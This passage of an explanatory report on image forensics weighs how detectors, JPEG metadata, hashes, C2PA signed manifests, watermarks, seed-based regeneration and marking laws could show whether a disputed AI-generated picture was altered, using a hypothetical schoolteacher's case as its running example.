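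The software must also record a test that failed to run as undecided, not as clean. Taroni and colleagues similarly distinguish negative evidence, where somebody looked and found nothing, from missing evidence. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that an early version of their system for detecting AI-generated images recorded a failed detector as a score of 0, which meant "confidently real". After they corrected this, the system could make the opposite error. When four of its five scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real picture, it reported a 99.85 per cent probability that AI had made the image.

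Three of the five scores came from versions of one detector. These versions prepared images in the same way, so they tended to fail together. Singh and colleagues found that requiring scores from at least two different detector designs prevented both failures they had observed.

### In court

There seems to be little published case law on testimony that a picture shows no trace of editing. In US federal courts, judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, partly by considering its known or potential error rate. For a clean result, the relevant error rate is the share of alterations the test misses. If a witness says only that the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of untouched images, the court learns almost nothing about how much a clean result proves.

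Jurors may be able to use the miss rate if somebody explains it. Thompson, Scurich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, gave mock juries of undergraduates a case in which investigators found no gunshot residue on a defendant accused of firing a gun. The juries were less likely to convict when the test would probably have detected any residue. Image tests are harder to explain because the chance of detection depends on the kind of edit somebody might have made.

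The starting odds can also decide a case when the test result is weak. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. With an equal mix of edits and even starting odds, the customer has a 64 per cent probability of being right after a clean result, which would be enough to win. If the other evidence had put that probability at 30 per cent before the test, a clean result would raise it only to 44 per cent, and the company would win.

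## What can file records, signatures and watermarks show instead?

An image file can hold records of its history alongside the pixels. Editing programs write some of these records automatically, and an image service can add others when it delivers the image, before anyone can alter it.

### What editing programs write into a file

JPEG lets each program choose its own quantisation steps, so the table in a file can indicate which program saved it last. Programs built on libjpeg normally scale the sample table in the JPEG standard. For a quality Q of 50 or more, each step is

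step = ⌊(S · T + 50) / 100⌋, with S = 200 − 2Q

where T is the value in the sample table. At quality 80, S is 40, and the first four sample values (16, 11, 10 and 16) become 6, 4, 4 and 6. Suppose the table in a suspect file begins with 6 and 5. S has to be 36, 38 or 40 to turn 16 into 6, but at least 42 to turn 11 into 5. No quality does both, so a program with other tables saved the file. Photoshop is one such program. Its ordinary JPEG dialogue offers 13 quality levels, each with its own table.

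An examiner compares the table with a collection taken from known cameras, phones and programs. A match often leaves several candidates, because unrelated products can share a table. A JPEG is a series of segments, and their arrangement can narrow the choice because the standard gives programs some freedom over it. Some programs put the brightness and colour tables in one segment and others in two. Photoshop also adds a segment for its own settings.

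Adobe's programs also write descriptive text in a format called XMP. It can include a document identifier and a list of saves, each with a time and the name of the program. Photoshop's DocumentAncestors field lists the identifiers of other documents from which somebody copied material, and its TextLayers field stores the wording of text layers. These fields can remain after flattening, so a flat JPEG may still contain the words that somebody typed over a generated picture.

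Most of these entries show that editing software saved the file, not that the content changed. Photoshop can record a save in the same way whether somebody trimmed a border or replaced a face. An "ancestor" may be a template that a designer has reused for years. A text layer is better evidence, because an examiner can look for its words in the picture, but someone may have hidden the layer before saving.

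The records are also easy to lose or fake. Screenshots don't preserve them, social networks often remove them, and free tools can rewrite them. Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, which presents a workflow from the forensic software company Amped Software, advises examiners to check timestamps, software tags and encoding details, but cautions that missing metadata does not prove manipulation. In the schoolteacher's case, the copy from the social network would have the network's own quantisation table and probably no XMP. A file on the customer's laptop might list a Photoshop save made after delivery. That would contradict a customer who claimed to have posted the download untouched, but it would not show what had changed.

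### Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes The Verge's report and the newspaper's email. The email warned that the program's AI features work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can cause photographs to be labelled as AI-generated in their metadata. The Times says it does not retouch photographs beyond minimal colour adjustments, so such a label would be wrong for its pictures.

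The labels come from a change Adobe began introducing in August. When somebody uses what Adobe calls a qualifying generative AI tool, its programs attach a record to the file, and users cannot turn this off. The record may include the program, the AI model, the date and time, an identifier, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified it. Adobe says that traditional AI-powered features do not add a record, but The Verge reported that it is not always clear which tools use AI, and that even older ones such as automated selection may now count. An examiner could find out which tools add one in a given version by testing each on a sample file.

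*AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) notes that going back to an older version may not avoid the labels, because generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may write them too. The article also describes a complaint that pictures edited with the Generative Remove tool in Lightroom, Adobe's program for developing photographs, kept the AI label even when the user had switched off Content Credentials, Adobe's optional editing history. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design.

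Even a correct label of this kind can show little about alteration. The file can record that AI modified the picture whether someone used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust or to replace a person. Pasting in a face from a photograph by hand would not trigger the automatic label, because it involves no generative tool. The date and time could be more useful to the schoolteacher's lawyer than the label. If the record in a file on the customer's laptop dates the use of a generative tool to an hour after delivery, somebody probably edited the picture in that hour.

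### Comparing hashes with a stored original

The service can record a hash of each file on delivery, so that later copies can be checked against it. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) hash. Two different files have about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match on purpose. A match therefore shows that the file is unaltered in the strictest sense, with every byte the same.

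If the company delivers a million pictures a day, their hashes take up 32 megabytes, compared with about two terabytes for the pictures at 2 megabytes each. The company can keep a hash after deleting the picture for privacy, but then it can only check whether a file that somebody else produces matches the hash.

In a dispute, the company that holds the record may also have an interest in the outcome. It could make a harmless picture after the complaint, store its hash and present it as the original. To rule this out, it has to commit to the hash before anybody knows which pictures will matter. It can ask an independent timestamp service to sign each hash, or combine the day's hashes into one value that depends on all of them and publish that value. To combine a million hashes, a program hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and reaches a single value after 20 rounds. To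 prove later that a picture was in the day's list, the company supplies the 20 hashes needed to recompute the published value, 640 bytes in all.

A byte comparison fails after any change to the file, including the removal of its metadata. The service can instead hash the decoded pixels, and a match shows that every pixel has kept its value, which is the second meaning. It can also hash each 64-by-64-pixel tile separately. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture has 256 tiles, and their hashes take up 8 kilobytes. If somebody pastes a face into a PNG and saves it losslessly, only the tiles under the face will fail to match, which shows where the edit is.

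One JPEG save is likely to make almost every tile fail, so no hash of this kind can tell the network's copy of the schoolteacher's picture from an altered one. If the company had kept the original, the examiner could post it to the same network, download it and subtract it from the disputed copy. After the same processing, unaltered copies should be nearly identical, and a changed face should stand out. A match would establish the third meaning, that the picture still shows the same thing. This would be the best possible evidence in this case, but neither side kept the original.

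### Signed manifests

A signed manifest puts the hash inside the file and adds a signature, so anybody can check it without asking the company. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see the result as Content Credentials. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest consists of assertions about the file, a claim that ties them together, and a digital signature that covers the claim.

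Every standard manifest must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called a hard binding, contains a hash of the file. For JPEG and PNG files, the C2PA specification recommends hashing the file's segments by name, and it allows the binding to leave out parts of the file. The binding must leave out at least the manifest, because the program can't hash the manifest before writing it.

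The signing program then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. To verify a file, a program repeats the calculations and checks the signer's certificate against C2PA's list of trusted issuers.

If a forger changes a face in a signed picture, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If the forger replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches its entry in the claim, and if the forger replaces the entry too, the signature fails. The forger can sign everything again with another key, but the verifying program will then report either a signer outside the trusted list or a listed signer other than the image service.

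An examiner wants the newest manifest in the file to come from the image service, record that the service created the picture, and match the file. This establishes that the bytes covered by the hash have not changed since signing, so the pixels and the content have not changed either.

If the image is later edited in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. C2PA calls the earlier file an ingredient. An ingredient can be the parent file from which the current picture was made, a component placed in it, or an input such as a prompt. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains that, in the company's business applications, a picture combined from several sources gets its own record, which includes the history of each source. For a layer composite, this can preserve a record of which files supplied the layers, which flattening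 would otherwise discard.

However, the old manifest's hash covers the unedited file, which the examiner may not have. The examiner learns that somebody edited the picture, and perhaps with what, but cannot recompute the hash from the edited version. A thumbnail sometimes helps, because the standard allows a signed thumbnail of the picture or of its ingredients. A thumbnail of the schoolteacher's picture as delivered could show whether it was harmless. Editing software can remove the thumbnail when it adds the old manifest to a new file, but it must record the removal. The specification forbids it from removing the list of actions or the hard binding in this way.

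The signer also doesn't vouch for everything in the record. The specification separates assertions that the signer makes from those it merely gathers, such as text that a user typed in. The hash may protect a camera's GPS position from later changes even if the signer doesn't guarantee that the position was right. C2PA says that Content Credentials don't show whether the recorded history is true, only whether the record is well formed, untampered and signed by somebody on the trusted list.

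A signer can therefore be wrong or be tricked. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to obtain a valid signature on a picture that the camera had not taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service. An image service could make a similar mistake if its signing system accepted uploaded files as its own output. C2PA now runs a programme that sets security requirements for makers of signing software, and the certificate records which level they reached.

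A manifest also becomes invalid when its certificate expires, unless it has a trusted timestamp. The signer can add one later, but only before the expiry date. In a lawsuit several years after delivery, the manifest's validity could depend on that timestamp.

Most often the manifest is missing. C2PA notes that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove manifests, and that social networks often show images at a different size or quality, so a missing manifest is not evidence of alteration. Anyone can also remove a manifest deliberately, alter the image and open it in an editor that signs its output. The resulting file has a valid manifest whose history begins with that editor. C2PA says that such a file can still be trusted based on its latest signer, but that this trust does not cover unrecorded changes made before the file was signed.

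For stripped files, the standard offers durable credentials. The service stores the manifest in a repository and links the picture to it by an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a short description computed from the visible content. Both can survive re-saving, so an examiner with the network's copy might recover the manifest. The hard binding would still not match the network's file, and C2PA does not allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace it. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review each result. The recovered manifest would identify the delivery and could include the thumbnail, which might be enough for a visual comparison.

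### Watermarks that survive edits

An invisible watermark changes the pixels, so it can't be separated from the image as a manifest can. The best-known one for generated images is Google's SynthID, which uses one neural network to add a faint signal and another to detect it. Google designed it to remain detectable after cropping, filters and lossy compression. This makes it a poor test of integrity, because the watermark can still be detected after someone has altered the image.

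Suppose the service adds 1 to the brightness of half the pixels and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret pattern w of +1s and −1s. A detector filters out most of the visible content, leaving a residual r, and computes

T = average of r · w over all pixels

T is about 1 in a marked picture and about 0 in an unmarked one. The unmarked value has a random error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the residual and N is the number of pixels. If σ is 10 and the picture has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the error is about 0.01. The table shows what happens when somebody replaces part of the picture with unmarked pixels.

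| Picture | Average T | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and untouched | 1.0 | 102 |
| One tenth replaced | 0.9 | 92 |
| Nine tenths replaced | 0.1 | 10 |
| Never marked | 0 | 0 |

The detector would report the watermark with near certainty even if nine tenths of the picture were gone. The watermark is evidence of the picture's origin because it shows that some of the pixels came from the service. But it could be present in an unaltered picture or in one where a face has been replaced.

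The same calculation on small squares could locate an edit. A 64-by-64-pixel square would average 6.4 standard errors above zero if the mark is intact and about zero if somebody has replaced the square. In an 8-by-8 square the difference is only 0.8 standard errors, so the detector would miss a small edit. Compression also weakens the signal. If saving the file left 30% of it, an untouched 64-by-64 square would average 1.9 standard errors, and the detector would confuse many untouched squares with edited ones. These numbers are illustrative, and SynthID's networks don't use this formula, but any watermark has less signal in a small region than in the whole picture.

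If the customer asks the same service to alter the picture, the service also marks the new version, so both versions pass. A mark can also end up on a picture that the service never made. In the simple scheme with one fixed pattern, somebody could average the residuals of 10,000 marked pictures, which would reduce the visible content to about 0.1 levels per pixel and leave the pattern at 1. They could then add the pattern to any picture. Well-designed watermarks vary the pattern or tie it to the content to prevent this.

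### Watermarks that break

A fragile watermark, by contrast, is designed so that any change destroys it. One classic design stores a code in the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes the pixel's brightness by at most one level. The service divides a greyscale picture into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and uses a secret key to compute a 64-bit code for each tile from the other seven bits of every pixel. An examiner with the key recomputes the codes, and a changed tile has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching its stored code.

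The code should also depend on the tile's position and on an identifier for the picture. Otherwise a forger could move marked tiles within a picture, or copy them from another picture by the same service, and every tile would still pass. With those precautions, the scheme establishes that the pixels have not changed, and the examiner needs neither the original nor a stored hash. But saving the picture as an ordinary JPEG breaks the scheme, so it would mark the schoolteacher's entire network copy as altered.

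Researchers have looked for marks that break only where somebody edits. Song, Luo and Wan (2025), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network from Meta that outlines the objects in a picture. Before release, the owner adds an invisible change δ to the picture x, chosen so that

SAM(x + δ) ≈ C at every pixel

where C is a constant. The network then finds no objects at all, as if it were looking at a blank sheet. If somebody later pastes in an object, the new pixels lack the matching change, and the network outlines them.

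A program finds δ by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to flatten the network's output, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. With ordinary attacks of this kind, the network could still detect edges and textures. Song and colleagues therefore concentrate the changes in fine patterns and add a term that preserves the picture's broad structure. Their method needs no training on examples of forgery, an advantage over detectors that recognise only familiar kinds of edit.

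Several features would limit the method in a dispute. Because the protection lies mostly in fine patterns, a network's re-encoding may weaken it and let objects reappear across an unaltered picture. The threshold is set by Otsu's method, which finds the best split of the values into two groups and will generally produce one even when there is only ordinary variation, so an examiner would need a separate rule for deciding that nothing has changed. The protection also uses no secret key, and SAM is public, so a forger could presumably edit the picture and then reapply the treatment, which would make it blank again.

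### Regenerating the picture

An image generator can in principle produce the same picture twice from the same inputs. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts from random numbers computed from a single number, the seed. If somebody has recorded the seed and all the other inputs, an examiner can run the model again and compare the output with the disputed picture.

For an exact match, all of the following have to be the same.

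| Input | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters, including its decoder | A new version computes different pixels |
| The prompt as the model received it, and any uploaded picture | Chat services often rewrite what the user typed |
| The seed and the program that turns it into random numbers | Two programs can give different numbers for the same seed |
| Size, number of steps, the noise-removal method and how strongly the prompt steers it | Each one changes the calculation |
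| Processor type, software version and number precision | Rounding differs |
| Watermarking, resizing and the final save | They change pixels after the decoder has finished |

Rounding is the least obvious condition. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the 16-bit format that many image models use, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because the computer rounds 2,049 back down each time. Adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Graphics processors split long sums in ways that depend on the hardware, the software and how many pictures they are making at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but some carry through the many layers and steps into the pixels.

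An exact match of the encoded file shows that the image was not altered in the first sense, and an exact match of the pixels shows that it was not altered in the second. The company needs only a complete log from the time of generation and an archived copy of the model. A mismatch is much harder to interpret. To find out how much one means, the company can regenerate, say, 1,000 logged pictures whose hashes it has kept. If 990 match exactly, a mismatch is good evidence that something changed the picture, but if only 200 match, it is very weak evidence.

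An approximate result can still help with the network's copy. Suppose the regenerated picture shows the same room as the disputed one, down to the folds in a curtain, but with a harmless figure. A random start would not reproduce those folds by chance, so the log must belong to this picture, and the figure must have changed after that run. The examiner has to make sure that the run used only the logged prompt and seed, because an editing model given the humiliating picture and asked for a harmless version could produce the same curtain and a convincing "original". The log also needs an independent timestamp, for the same reason a stored hash does.

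Outsiders can often regenerate an image themselves if it came from a model that anyone can download. Some popular programs for running Stable Diffusion write the prompt, seed and settings into the PNG they save, so a file from the customer's own computer may contain everything needed except the model. If the log lacks only the seed, and the program chose from about 4.3 billion possible seeds, trying them all at five seconds each would take one processor about 680 years.

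Images from commercial services are harder to regenerate. The models run on shared machines that handle many requests at once, and the user may never see the seed or the rewritten prompt. Google Cloud's Imagen models, now discontinued, accepted a seed only if the developer had switched off the watermark. Once a company retires a model, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3, only that company could regenerate the model's images, and only if it has kept the model working.

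### Which services mark their images

Adoption of signed manifests is growing quickly. In February, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials. OpenAI attaches C2PA manifests to images its models generate, Google embeds SynthID watermarks in images from its models, and Adobe attaches manifests across its products. Whoever runs a publicly released model decides whether its images are marked. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark, but a user could disable it by deleting one line.

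Outsiders can check a manifest because the standard is public and C2PA's verification library is open source. Anyone can also upload a file to Adobe's Inspect web page. Watermarks are harder to check independently because the company that made the mark usually keeps the detector. Users can upload a picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it contains SynthID, and Meta now has a tool that checks whether AI created or edited a file, according to Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?* (October 2026). These tools mostly show an image's origin and reveal little about whether it was altered, as with the label on Trump's picture of the White House column.

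A visible label is even weaker evidence, because anyone can add one, crop it out or paint over it. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* (2026) distinguishes such labels, which tell viewers that AI was involved, from machine-readable records of how an image was made and edited.

### What the law requires

Laws now push companies to mark AI output, mainly for the sake of disclosure. California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and must offer a free tool for detecting it. Since the same month, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated or manipulated output in a machine-readable form, except for tools that only assist with standard editing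 or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Adobe cites both laws as the reason for its automatic records.

Since September 2025, China has required service providers to put a label in the metadata of all generated content, as *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* explains. Platforms must check for the label, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge it. South Korea's AI Framework Act also requires a label, but neither the law nor the official guidance specifies whether the label belongs in the metadata.

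None of these marking duties requires the service to keep the delivered picture or its hash. California's identifier could still help in the schoolteacher's case, if the company's log linked it to a prompt, a time and a stored file. From January 2027, California will also forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards, where technically feasible. But if a network re-encodes the picture and keeps the original manifest, the manifest will no longer match the file. To preserve a usable chain, the network would have to sign its own version and include the service's manifest as an ingredient. The examiner would then have to trust the network's claim that it had only resized and re-saved the picture.
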